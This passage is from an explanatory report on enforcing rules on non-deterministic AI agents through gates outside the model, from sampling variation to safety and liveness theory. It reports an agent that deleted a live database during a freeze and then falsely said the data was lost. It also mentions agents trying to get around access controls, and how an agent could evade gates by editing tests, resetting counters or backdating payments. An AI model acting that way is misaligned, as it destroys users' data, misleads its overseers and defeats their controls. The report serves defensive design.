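# Can Non-Deterministic AI Systems Be Made Reliably Compliant by Rules Enforced Outside the Model?

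## Agents that vary and rules applied from outside

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. It proposes actions through software tools, receives the results and proposes more actions until it finishes its task. Companies use agents to answer customers, write and run code, book travel and pay invoices. Given the same task twice, an agent may take different steps. Its owners still want it to obey fixed rules, such as a spending limit, a ban on disclosing medical records or a deadline for answering complaints. These rules may come from law, a contract or management. One option is to leave the model unchanged and enforce the rules outside it, with a separate program that checks each action before it takes effect. Whether this makes the agent reliably compliant depends on the rule and on what anyone can show about a system whose behavior varies.

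### From sampled text to a payment

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, giving a token with score $x_i$ the probability $p_i = e^{x_i} / \sum_j e^{x_j}$. The software around the model then samples, which means it draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It appends that token and runs the model again on the longer text. Suppose a model is replying to a customer's complaint about a late parcel, and the next token can only be "refund", with a score of 2, or "escalate", with a score of 1. Softmax gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%, so about one run in four produces "escalate". In every run, the rest of the reply builds on whichever word was drawn.

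A setting called temperature changes the odds. The software divides every score by the temperature before it applies softmax, so at 0.5 "refund" rises to 88% and at 2 it falls to 62%. At zero, by convention, the software always takes the highest-scoring token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that commercial services still return varying answers at zero because of the way servers process requests in batches. Customers also can't count on being able to set the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets it on Claude Haiku 5.5, released that October, can fail with an error. Companies therefore need to plan for variation. A company that runs an agent ten thousand times a month should expect about ten occurrences of anything the agent does with a probability of one in a thousand.

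Sampling by itself produces only text. To let the model act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." It outputs a structured request that names a tool and fills in the arguments, and ordinary code carries out the request. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same arrangement and includes refunds for lost orders among its examples.

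For example, an assistant might handle email and payments for a small firm that limits payments to €500 per recipient per day. A manager types "pay the Harlow invoice".

1. The application sends the model this message along with the definitions of three tools, which search the mailbox, send an email and transfer money.
2. The model produces a call to the mailbox tool. The application runs the search, finds an invoice for €400 from Harlow Print and appends it to the conversation.
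3. The application runs the model again on the longer conversation. This time the sampled text is a call to the transfer tool, with "Harlow Print" as the recipient and 400 as the amount. No money has moved. The payment is still a short piece of structured text in the application's memory.
4. A program that stands between this text and the bank reads the call. The ledger shows that Harlow has already received €200 today. Since 200 + 400 exceeds 500, the program blocks the call and returns a message with the reason.
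5. The application appends the refusal and runs the model once more. The model might now propose €300, or an email asking the manager what to do, or the same €400 again. Suppose it proposes €300. The program allows it, the application's code calls the bank, and the money moves.
6. The model writes a closing message that contains no tool call, and the loop ends.

The program in step 4 is a gate. An action is one tool call with its arguments, an episode is the whole run from request to closing message, and the trace is the ordered list of actions that took effect. Here the trace contains a mailbox search and a €300 transfer, but not the blocked €400 transfer.

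Any of the model's actions in this example could have been different. It might have split the invoice into two payments of €200, and the gate would then have allowed the first and blocked the second. But the gate always returns the same result for the same call and the same ledger.

### What a gate is

*Reason Less, Verify More*, a paper on agents that break policy without anyone noticing, gives a compact definition. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) a gate is a function

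$$g(\text{tool name}, \text{arguments}, \text{database state}) \rightarrow \{\text{allow}, \text{reject}\}$$

that calls no language model and changes no data. Several gates can stand in a row, and the first to reject a call ends the matter. The agent receives the rejection in place of the tool's result and may plan again. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, adds a third possible decision, substitution, in which the gate replaces the proposed action with another one. Ray also stresses the timing. The gate must decide before the action commits, since nobody can unsend an email or count on getting a transfer back.

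Gates of this kind are already in common use. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lets developers attach scripts, called hooks, that run before a tool call. According to Anthropic's documentation, the script receives the tool's name and arguments, and if it exits with code 2, it blocks the call and the model receives the script's explanation. One example in the documentation stops the agent from editing files that hold passwords and other settings.

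Developers can also reduce what a gate has to check. OpenAI advises them not to let the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. If the customer has picked an order from a menu, the refund tool should not take an order number from the model. The code should supply it, so the model cannot refund the wrong order.

A gate's usefulness depends on what happens when it breaks and on where the tool runs. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* let a call through if their own code fails, to avoid blocking legitimate work. A Claude Code hook that crashes also lets the action proceed in most cases, unless the developer has configured it otherwise. This default is sensible for a formatting rule, but it looks wrong for a payment limit, because any failure in the check suspends the rule. Some tools, including web search, run on the model provider's servers, and Anthropic has usually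 executed such a call by the time the application learns of it. A gate in the customer's own code is too late for those calls, so the customer has to rely on the provider's controls, such as a list of permitted websites.

### Hard and soft enforcement

Instead of using the gate, a firm could tell the model in its instructions never to pay any recipient more than €500 a day. *From Alignment to Access Control*, a survey by IBM security researcher Nathalie Baracaldo (2026), places enforcement mechanisms like these on a scale from hard to soft. Hard mechanisms, such as passwords and access permissions, are deterministic and often come with guarantees. Soft mechanisms depend on what a model will probably do, so they guarantee nothing.

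Baracaldo calls a rule that exists only in a prompt "Pretty Please" enforcement, because the model usually complies but nothing forces it to. She attributes the method's popularity to convenience, since people can write any rule into a prompt, even one that no programmer would know how to code, and it will at least look enforced. Such a rule can fail by chance, because an attacker has hidden contrary instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, or because something trivial goes wrong. Baracaldo cites a 2026 experiment by Jha and colleagues in which agents met simulated errors such as a missing file, with no attacker involved, and 64.7% of the affected runs ended in dangerous actions, including attempts to get around access controls.

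Soft enforcement is still reasonable for some rules. Baracaldo sorts rules on a second scale, from strict to fuzzy. A list of forbidden words is strict, and a program can match it exactly. "Prevent hateful speech" is fuzzy, and a trained classifier is a reasonable tool for it even though it is sometimes wrong. She knows of no deterministic remedy for sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter and agree. She objects to leaving a strict rule to a prompt when a hard mechanism exists for it. Even when the gate enforces the €500 limit, stating the limit in the prompt makes the assistant less likely to propose €400 for Harlow, which avoids a refusal and a second attempt.

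As models get better at following instructions, a request that succeeds 999 times in 1,000 may be good enough for some rules. Baracaldo grants that further training narrows the gap but maintains that no method so far is guaranteed to close it. How much the remaining failures matter depends on how often the agent runs and how much harm one violation does.

Enforcement outside the agent can still be soft. Claude Code, for example, also offers hooks that pass the proposed action to a second language model and act on its verdict. The agent cannot decline this check, but the verdict is itself a model's output. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes a system for compiling written policies into gates, compares a fixed gate with a language-model verifier on simulated airline customer service. The fixed gate took about three microseconds per decision. The verifier needed 347 model calls over 250 simulated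 conversations, one for each action that would have changed a record. When a locally run model did the verifying, the agent completed 16% of tasks correctly in all five attempts, against 32% with the fixed gate. That gap is specific to a weaker verifier. Even the 32% is not high, because blocking a wrong action does not give the agent the right one.

### A database deleted during a freeze

Baracaldo keeps returning to an incident from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an application with a Replit agent that writes and runs code from plain-language instructions. The agent deleted the live database during a freeze in which Lemkin had told it to change nothing. Fortune (2025) reported that data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies was lost. SaaStr says it had warned the agent eleven times in capital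 letters.

According to the same account, only the warnings protected the live data, because the application used a single database for both testing and live business, and the agent could write to it. When some queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands. It then falsely stated that nobody could restore the data, which SaaStr later recovered. Press coverage emphasized the agent's later admission of fault, but that admission is also sampled text and is weak evidence of the cause.

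Baracaldo attributed the incident to a soft rule where a hard one was needed, namely access permissions checked at a point the agent could not bypass. Replit's remedy supports her view. Within days, it announced separate databases for development and live use, with the agent confined by default to the development database. An agent without write access to the live data cannot delete it, however many times it runs and whatever it samples. A code freeze is harder to enforce this way, because an agent whose job is to change code needs permission to change it. Replit also announced a mode in which the agent only plans, but SaaStr doubted that even this would enforce a freeze.

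### Five rules for one assistant

A spending limit and a freeze are simple as rules go. The email and payments assistant is more instructive with a fuller set:

- **Rule A.** No recipient gets more than a fixed sum a day.
- **Rule B.** After the user revokes the assistant's access, it sends nothing.
- **Rule C.** Personal data never goes to an unapproved recipient.
- **Rule D.** Every refund request gets an answer within 14 days.
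- **Rule E.** Customer data serves only the purpose for which the firm collected it.

Rules A to C follow the running example in Ray, where the assistant has the same two powers. Rule D stands for the many obligations that come with a deadline, and rule E for a principle common in data-protection law. All five are narrower than the texts behind them. Baracaldo notes that a machine cannot currently apply a statute such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as written, so somebody must first break it down into particular requirements.

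Enforcing these similarly worded rules requires quite different knowledge. For rule A, a program needs the recipient, the amount, a trustworthy clock and a running total. For rule B, it needs to know whether the user has revoked access. For rule C, it must determine whether a piece of text contains personal data, which requires interpreting the text rather than looking something up. An assistant can breach rule D by doing nothing, which leaves no action for a gate to inspect. Under rule E, one of two identical database queries may be permitted and the other prohibited, because one serves the customer's order and the other a marketing campaign.

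The question of whether outside rules can make a varying system reliably compliant therefore divides into three. What can a gate guarantee, whatever the model proposes? Which facts that a rule depends on can a gate not detect, because they require judgement or concern the purpose of an action? And what can tests, proofs and records establish, for a regulator or a court, about an agent whose next run may differ from every previous one?

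## Why the same agent behaves differently, and when that matters to a rule

An agent given the same task twice may act differently because its software samples tokens at random, the servers round their arithmetic differently between runs, the material it reads has changed, or the provider has changed the model. A company can remove some of this variation, though doing so has drawbacks, and some is outside its control. Much of the variation does not affect whether the agent obeys a rule.

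### Random draws

Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, ran each prompt 20 or 30 times on two small models and counted the distinct answers. At a temperature of 0.7, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave a new answer in almost every run. At zero, it gave roughly five to seven distinct answers per prompt, or 24% of the number of runs. The count treats any change of wording as a new answer, so it overstates differences in meaning. Still, the results show that sampling accounts for most of the variation in wording, and that some remains at temperature zero.

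Sampling is repeatable in principle because a computer generates its random draws from a number called a seed, and the same seed produces the same draws. OpenAI has offered customers a seed setting, but it promises in its documentation only that outputs will "mostly be identical". A temperature setting can also fail unnoticed. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores any temperature a developer sets. A firm that once set the temperature to zero could move to this model and still believe that sampling is off.

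### Rounding on a busy server

The word "mostly" in OpenAI's promise has to do with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000 and stores the result, 1,004, as 1,000. Adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it stores as 1,010. A language model computes its scores from very long sums of this kind.

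A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently depending on how many requests there are. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores at a busy moment and at a quiet one. A calculation is batch-invariant if each request gets the same result whatever else is in the batch. Engineers often blamed the variation on parallel hardware, where many processor cores finish their share of a sum in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines rejects that explanation because a graphics processor that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times returns exactly the same bits each time.

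To measure the effect, the laboratory asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens and diverged at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the laboratory replaced the standard calculations with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 answers were identical.

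The split came at a word where two continuations were both reasonable, which seems to be typical. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran four open models 50 times per prompt on four kinds of processor and recorded the token probabilities. Rounding moved the probabilities noticeably when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9, and hardly at all near 0 or 1. This follows from the softmax formula, because with two candidate tokens, a small change in one token's score moves its probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)$ times that change. If the score shifts by 0.1, a probability of 50% moves by 2.5 percentage points, while a probability of 99% moves by less than a tenth of a point. An agent is therefore more exposed to rounding when its instructions make refunding and escalating equally reasonable than when they settle which to do.

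Removing the effect used to slow systems down considerably. In the laboratory's speed test, on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with batch-invariant calculations and 42 after some tuning. *LLM-42* (2026) reported in January that a single request needing repeatable output could cut the throughput of everything in its batch by 56%. The slowdown has since shrunk. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports batch-invariant output at 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal delay per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into two widely used serving programs. It also reports that, without batch invariance, changing only the load on one of those programs changed its answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%.

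Besides varying its batches, a server may process a long prompt in pieces or reuse stored results from an earlier request. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the same two deterministic modes under these variations. With one small model, most configurations matched perfectly, but with another, Google's Gemma3-4B, every configuration produced some mismatched scores in every category of test. They then built a server with a machine-checked proof that two requests with the same prompt and sampler state get identical outputs for as long as both run. Their definition of determinism covers only repetition so, as they point out, a system can satisfy it and still produce the wrong tokens.

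### Changed inputs and changed models

Deterministic servers repeat an output only when the input is the same, and an agent seldom receives the same input twice. When Nicholson swapped synonyms into the prompts at temperature zero, gpt-4o-mini's share of distinct answers rose from 24% to 57%. A payments assistant gets a new input if a manager types "settle Harlow's bill" instead of "pay the Harlow invoice", or if a supplier's email arrives a minute earlier. Differences also compound during an episode. A slightly different mailbox search returns different messages, which the model reads before choosing its next action.

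Model updates change an agent's behavior over a longer timescale. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of how fairness audits expire, distinguishes product drift from version drift. Product drift is a dated, announced change, as when Google began routing requests for gemini-3.7-flash to version 3.8 on October 8, 2026. Version drift is an undated change in how a provider serves a model under the same name. Even announced changes may appear only in a changelog and not in the model's response, where an auditor would notice them. OpenAI's seed documentation describes a partial remedy. Each response includes a "system fingerprint" that changes when the company updates the model's weights or the servers' configuration. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that without something like this, a firm may not be using the model named in its compliance documents.

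Chance variation and changes to the provider's system are easy to confuse. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests an unannounced change to the provider's infrastructure, which is possible, but a single repeat cannot rule out chance.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes a simple measure of what an update has changed:

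$$D = \Pr[\text{old}(x) \neq \text{new}(x)]$$

Here $x$ is a request drawn at random from the firm's test pool, and $\text{old}(x)$ and $\text{new}(x)$ are the outcomes the two versions give for it, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a human. If a firm replays 1,000 stored refund requests and 30 of them get a different outcome from the new version, $D$ is 3%. The changes may be improvements, so the firm can use the replay only to find which requests to inspect. The formula assumes that each version always gives the same outcome for the same request. Two runs of an unchanged agent may well disagree on 2% of requests through sampling alone, so the firm should first run the old version twice and compare that rate of disagreement with $D$.

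### Which parts of an agent's behavior vary

All of this concerns text and outcomes in general, but a gate checks tool calls. Yagubyan (2026) measured tool calls directly in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* Six models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times, producing 1,140 traces. The tasks included looking up contacts, scheduling meetings and sending email. The tools were simulated and always returned the same result for the same call, so any difference between runs came from the model and the servers running it. Temperature was 1.0, the usual default.

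Yagubyan compared the runs of each task in pairs, in two ways. Tool-sequence similarity looks only at which tools the agent called and in what order. For two sequences $s$ and $s'$ it equals

$$1 - \frac{d(s, s')}{\max(|s|, |s'|)}$$

where $d$ is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. If one run searches the mailbox, transfers money and sends an email, and another skips the email, the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Argument consistency compares what the agent put into the calls. It divides the number of argument values that two calls share by the number of distinct values in both together. Two transfers to Harlow Print, one of €400 and one of €300, share the recipient but not the amount, so they score one in three.

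Average consistency was 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since changing one of two arguments lowers a call's score to 0.33, and calls to different tools at the same step score zero. But it is plausible that arguments vary more than tool sequences. Agents mostly followed the same procedure and filled in the details differently. Argument consistency fell to 0.52 for vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", compared with 0.72 for well-specified tasks. Rewriting the request looked like a better way to reduce variation than switching models.

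In the running example, variation in the arguments is a problem for rules A and C. Rule A, the daily limit, depends on the recipient and amount arguments, and rule C, on personal data, depends on the recipient and message text arguments. Rule B is less affected, because once the user has revoked access, sending anything is a violation.

Yagubyan found that variation in arguments did not predict task failure (the correlation was 0.12, too weak to distinguish from chance) and called it benign. Agents that varied their tool sequences failed more often. In the half of cases with the most stable sequences, 90% of runs were correct, against 61% in the rest. But an agent can complete a task and still break a rule. In one task, the agent had to find Alice's address and tell her that a meeting had moved to 3 p.m. The scoring checked that the agent looked her up and sent her an email that mentioned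 3 p.m. An email that also gave her a colleague's private phone number would have passed, though it could have broken rule C.

Variation that is harmless to the task can also cause trouble for a carelessly written gate. A contact lookup that ignores capital letters treats "Alice" and "alice" as the same person, so either spelling works. But a gate that adds up daily payments by recipient name might treat "Harlow Print" and "Harlow Print Ltd" as two suppliers and allow each €500. It should add them up by bank account instead.

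The six models date from 2024 and 2025. Current models are far more capable, but their results still vary between runs. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave recent models difficult programming tasks and ran each task five times. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, but in all five runs on only nine. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent, earning full credit at least once on 36 tasks and in all five runs on 15. These scores measure finished work, not differences in tool calls, so they cannot be compared with Yagubyan's figures.

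### Does compliance require the same output?

The outputs of such agents vary, but this does not by itself prevent them from complying with most rules, because most rules do not require the same output every time.

A rule like A defines a set of permitted actions, which depends on the circumstances. If Harlow has already received €200 today, any further payment of up to €300 is in the set. Write $s$ for the circumstances and $P(s)$ for the set of actions the rule permits in them. The agent complies if every action $a$ that it takes satisfies $a \in P(s)$. It is deterministic if it always takes the same action given the same input. Neither property implies the other. An agent that always pays Harlow €400 in these circumstances is deterministic but breaks the rule every time, while one that randomly pays €100, €250 or €300 never breaks it. A gate's guarantee can therefore hold even when the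 agent's behaviour varies, because the gate only has to test whether an action is in the set, not predict which action the agent will take.

Consistency, the degree to which an agent's repeated runs resemble each other, is imperfect evidence of reliability. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared 8,000 runs by four models on question-answering tasks and found that more consistent agents were right more often. On the hardest questions, this relationship reversed for three of the four models. Of the 61 pairings of a hard question with a model that behaved consistently on it, 52 were scored wrong. A high error rate was to be expected, because "hard" questions were defined as those the models did badly on overall. Even so, an agent can be consistently wrong, and a firm that looked only at consistency would take it for reliable.

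Determinism helps engineers find the cause of a violation, because they can reproduce it by replaying the same input. It also means that one test is enough to show what the agent does with that input. But the test doesn't show what the agent will do if the request is reworded or the mailbox has one more message in it, and users will often make such changes.

The second premise holds, in a weaker form, for rules that compare one case with another. If two customers make the same claim about the same late parcel, a duty of equal treatment may require the same decision for both. A refund for one and a refusal for the other could each be permitted on its own, so a check on a single action can detect the problem only if it also has access to earlier decisions. Even this rule requires only that the decisions match, so the letters to the two customers can be worded differently.

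### Process equivalence and the exit check

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, turn this idea into a definition. They ask which differences between two results matter to whatever happens next. Let $\pi$ be a function that keeps only the properties the next step of the process uses and discards the rest. Two results $y$ and $y'$ are process-equivalent when

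$$y \equiv y' \iff \pi(y) = \pi(y')$$

For rule A, $\pi$ would keep the recipient's account, the amount and the date of a payment, and discard the reference line, so two payments that differ only in their reference lines are equivalent.

The work itself can then vary freely until it reaches an exit check $G$, which decides whether the result takes effect:

$$G(s^-, \pi(y)) = \text{accept} \iff \pi(y) \models C$$

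Here $s^-$ is the approved state from which the work began, $C$ is a list of conditions fixed in advance, and $\models$ means that the result satisfies them. Two results that aren't equivalent can both pass, such as paying €300 today and paying €200 today. The exit check therefore requires the result to be in a permitted set, like a gate, but it can also come at the end of a long stretch of work.

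Mandl and colleagues illustrate this with a programming agent that has to make a payment service reject invalid bank account numbers. Each run must meet seven conditions, including that invalid numbers produce a particular error code, all existing tests still pass, the code uses no unapproved library, and the agent has not altered the acceptance tests. They imagine three runs. The first meets every condition and is accepted. The second may work just as well, but the check rejects it because it uses an unapproved library. The third has differently structured code but the same relevant properties as the first, so the check accepts it too. The condition against altering the acceptance tests matters a good deal, because an agent that can edit the criteria can pass any check.

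The check is only as good as $\pi$ and $C$. Suppose nobody specified whether account numbers may contain lowercase letters. One accepted version might allow them while another rejects them, and the check would miss the difference. For rule C, $\pi$ would also have to include whether the message contains personal data, which no field of the tool call records. The proposal is conceptual so far, and Mandl and colleagues have not measured whether it makes real projects more stable.

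Where to put the check depends on which actions can be undone. An assistant can write and discard ten drafts of an email without consequences, so the check can wait until it is about to send one. If an effect is both irreversible and hard to check, Mandl and colleagues recommend human approval, or leaving the language model out of that step.

### Constraints that reduce variation

Some organizations will still want an agent to follow the same steps each time, if only so that an auditor can trace them. Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, tested how far a harness, a control program around the agent, can ensure this. Two small open models each performed two tasks, calculating expected losses on a set of loans and classifying the clauses of a contract. The basic harness took the agent through four fixed steps, allowed one tool at each step, checked the tool's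 output and limited the number of retries. Before the agent could call a tool, a stricter version also required a plan in a fixed format and rejected any plan that did not match the permitted steps.

Dhage ran every combination 100 times and counted the runs whose complete record exactly matched the most common one.

| Task and model | No harness | Basic harness | Basic harness and checked plan |
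|---|---|---|---|
| Loan losses, Qwen-2.5-7B | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Contract clauses, Qwen-2.5-7B | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Loan losses, Gemma-3-27B | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Contract clauses, Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 38% | 100% |

The basic harness helped significantly in one case and hurt significantly in two. Dhage examined the records layer by layer and found that the tools, steps and final outputs were nearly identical in successful runs, with or without the harness. Nearly all the variation was in the wording of the plans, such as "load_document" in one run and "Load Document" in another, and one such difference was enough to prevent an exact match.

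This makes the last column less impressive than it looks. With the stricter harness, the record no longer contains the model's own wording of the plan, only the approved list of steps and tools, so much of the improvement comes from leaving out a difference that never affected the work. In the terms of Mandl and colleagues, the first measurement used too fine a $\pi$ and the second used a better one. The two remaining failures, both with Qwen on the loan task, were real, because the model did not call the required tool even after retries.

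The checked plan also helped Qwen finish 14 to 25% faster than with no harness, but Gemma took 41 to 47% longer, probably because it had to redo its plans more often. Both tasks follow a single path that the designer knew in advance. The email and payments assistant cannot work that way, because its next step depends on what it finds in the mailbox. Its owner can fix which actions are permitted, but has to leave their order largely to the model.

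## Which rules a gate can enforce with certainty

A gate can guarantee a rule, whatever the agent proposes, if every violation of the rule ends in an action that the gate can recognize and refuse. The daily spending limit (rule A) and the ban on sending after revocation (rule B) meet this condition. The 14-day deadline (rule D) does not, because a deadline can pass without any action for the gate to refuse. Most of the theory behind these results is older than language models. It applies to agents with the important change that many of an agent's actions are irreversible.

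### Safety and liveness

A rule is a property if an observer can judge each trace without comparing it with other traces. A property $P$ is then the set of traces that comply. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the standard definitions of two kinds of property, safety and liveness. It treated every trace as infinite so that the same definitions cover programs that stop and programs that run forever. For an agent that stops, one can fill the rest of the trace with "no action" entries.

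A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. Write $\sigma$ for an infinite trace, $\sigma_i$ for its first $i$ entries and $\beta$ for any infinite continuation. $P$ is a safety property if, for every $\sigma$,

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

Every trace that violates a safety property has an initial part after which nothing can undo the violation. Rule A is a safety property because once Harlow Print has received €600 in one day, nothing the assistant does afterwards can bring that day's total back under the €500 limit. Rule B is also a safety property because the first email sent after the user revokes access already violates it.

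A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens. For every finite trace $\alpha$,

$$\exists \beta:\ \alpha\beta \in P$$

so every finite trace still has a continuation that complies. "Every refund request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property. After three years of silence the answer could still come tomorrow, so an observer can never point to the moment at which the agent broke the rule.

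Many rules combine safety and liveness. "Pay every approved invoice, and pay nothing without approval" has a safety part (no unapproved payments) and a liveness part (approved invoices eventually get paid). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property $P$ splits in this way. Let $\bar{P}$ be the set of traces whose every finite prefix can be extended to a trace in $P$. This is the smallest safety property that contains $P$. Let $L$ contain every trace except those that are in $\bar{P}$ but not in $P$. Then $P = \bar{P} \cap L$, and $L$ is a liveness property because every finite trace $\alpha$ can be extended to a trace in $L$. If $\alpha$ has a continuation in $P$, that continuation is also in $L$. If it has none, then none of its continuations is in $\bar{P}$, so all of them are in $L$. A firm can therefore give the safety part of any such rule to a gate and look for another way to secure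 the liveness part.

### Why monitors enforce only safety properties

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which policies one can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping the program when its next step would break the policy. Firewalls and the access checks in operating systems work like this. Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, for three reasons:

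- The monitor sees a single run, so it can enforce only rules that apply to each trace separately. Whether a secret has influenced an output depends on what the program would have done with a different secret, which makes it a fact about a set of traces.
- The monitor doesn't know the future. If the trace so far breaks the rule, the monitor can't let it stand in the hope that later steps will repair it, because the program might stop right there.
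- The monitor has to reject a violating trace after a finite number of steps, or it never rejects it at all.

Together, these conditions define a safety property. Everything a monitor can enforce is a safety property, but Schneider pointed out that there are some safety properties a monitor cannot enforce. Rule D is one of them.

Several gates in a row enforce all of their rules at once, so a firm can write and test each one separately. A gate for a strict rule also enforces any looser rule that follows from it. For example, a gate that limits payments to €400 also enforces a €500 limit, although it blocks some legitimate payments.

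Schneider's monitors stop the program at the first attempted violation, whereas the payments gate returns a refusal. Schneider also considered monitors that notify the program instead of stopping it, and this change does not affect which policies they can enforce.

### An automaton for the daily limit

Schneider wrote policies of this kind as security automata. An automaton has a set of states and a table that lists the actions permitted in each state and the state each action leads to. The monitor stops any action that the table doesn't list for the current state. One of his examples, a ban on sending messages after reading a file, needs only two states. Rule B has the same structure. Its automaton starts in "active", where sending is permitted, and moves to "revoked" when the user withdraws access. In "revoked", the table has no entry for sending an email or transferring money.

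Rule A needs arithmetic as well. Ray handles it with one counter, $\text{spent}_{k,w}$, for each recipient $k$ and day $w$. Every counter starts at zero. When the agent proposes to transfer an amount $v$ to $k$ on day $w$, the gate tests

$$\text{spent}_{k,w} + v \leq c$$

where $c$ is the limit. If the test succeeds, the gate allows the transfer and adds $v$ to the counter. Otherwise it blocks the transfer and leaves the counter alone. With a limit of €500, a short series of proposals might go as follows (Oakes Paper is a second supplier).

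| Proposed transfer | Counter before | Test | Decision | Counter after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, €200 to Harlow | 0 | 200 ≤ 500 | Allow | 200 |
| Monday, €400 to Harlow | 200 | 600 > 500 | Block | 200 |
| Monday, €450 to Oakes | 0 | 450 ≤ 500 | Allow | 450 |
| Monday, €300 to Harlow | 200 | 500 ≤ 500 | Allow | 500 |
| Monday, €1 to Harlow | 500 | 501 > 500 | Block | 500 |
| Tuesday, €400 to Harlow | 0 | 400 ≤ 500 | Allow | 400 |

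If the agent made the same proposals in another order, the gate might refuse different ones. For example, if €400 to Harlow came first on Monday, the gate would allow it and then block the €200 and the €300. But no order can take a recipient's total for the day above €500.

The guarantee depends on where the numbers the gate checks come from. In Ray's design, a trusted clock dates each transfer. If the model filled in the date, it could evade a daily limit by spreading €2,500 over five future dates. Schneider requires that the controlled program be unable to write to the automaton's state, because an agent that can reset the counters can exceed any limit they enforce. Every transfer must also pass through the gate, and real systems often leave a way around it.

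Schneider saw no reason to think that policies in practical use need much memory, although some safety properties require a record that grows forever. To enforce Rule A, the gate needs one counter for each recipient paid today, and it can delete yesterday's counters.

### Monitors that hold actions back

A monitor with more ways to intervene can enforce more rules. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert actions of their own. They considered a monitor effective if it met two requirements that researchers had already proposed. It must be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it does not interfere with a program that already obeys the rule.

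An edit automaton can hold back an action while letting the program continue as if the action had gone through. If the sequence of actions later turns out to be acceptable, the automaton releases everything it has held. Databases similarly make a transaction's changes permanent only when the whole transaction is complete. This technique lets edit automata enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties, subject to mild conditions, such as that a program can check whether a finite sequence complies. A property is a renewal property if an infinite sequence complies with it exactly when infinitely many of the sequence's finite opening stretches do. The class includes every safety property and some liveness properties.

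Ray's example is the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". It is not a safety property, because a confirmation could still arrive after any payment. An edit automaton enforces the rule by holding each payment until the agent issues the confirmation, then releasing both. If no confirmation comes, the payment never goes out, so the rule still holds.

Even edit automata can't enforce every rule of this type. In Ray's version, a single confirmation covers all earlier payments. Suppose instead that each payment needs its own confirmation, and the agent always makes a new payment before confirming the last one. Every payment is eventually confirmed, but at least one is always unconfirmed, so the automaton never reaches a point where it can release the actions it is holding. Ligatti and colleagues give a similar example, in which a program must eventually close every resource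 it opens.

The technique also works only if the monitor can fake an action convincingly. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible for some actions, such as sending an email when the program needs a reply. The recipient can't reply until the real message is sent, so the monitor can't wait for the reply before deciding whether to allow the message. The same applies to a payment if the next step depends on a receipt from the bank.

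Ray's gates therefore cannot delay actions. They must allow, block or replace each action when the agent proposes it, and Ray proves that gates with this limit cannot enforce the pay-then-confirm rule.

1. Suppose that the agent is about to pay and then confirm. This obeys the rule, so a transparent gate has to allow the payment.
2. Now suppose that the agent is about to pay and then do nothing. At the moment of payment, this looks exactly the same to the gate, so it allows the payment again. The money has gone, no confirmation follows, and the gate is not sound.

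Replacing the payment with another action doesn't help. If the replacement has a different effect, the gate has interfered with a compliant agent, and if it has the same effect, the money is still spent.

A firm that wants this rule has better options than a more sophisticated gate. If the confirmation is an internal approval that doesn't depend on the payment, the firm can reverse the order and require the confirmation first. "No payment without an earlier confirmation" is a safety property, and the two-state automaton for rule B needs only small changes to enforce it. If the confirmation is a message to the recipient, the firm can replace the payment tool with one that uses ordinary code to make the payment and then send the message. The agent then can't do one without the other, although the email system could still fail between the two steps.

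### The exact boundary for a gate

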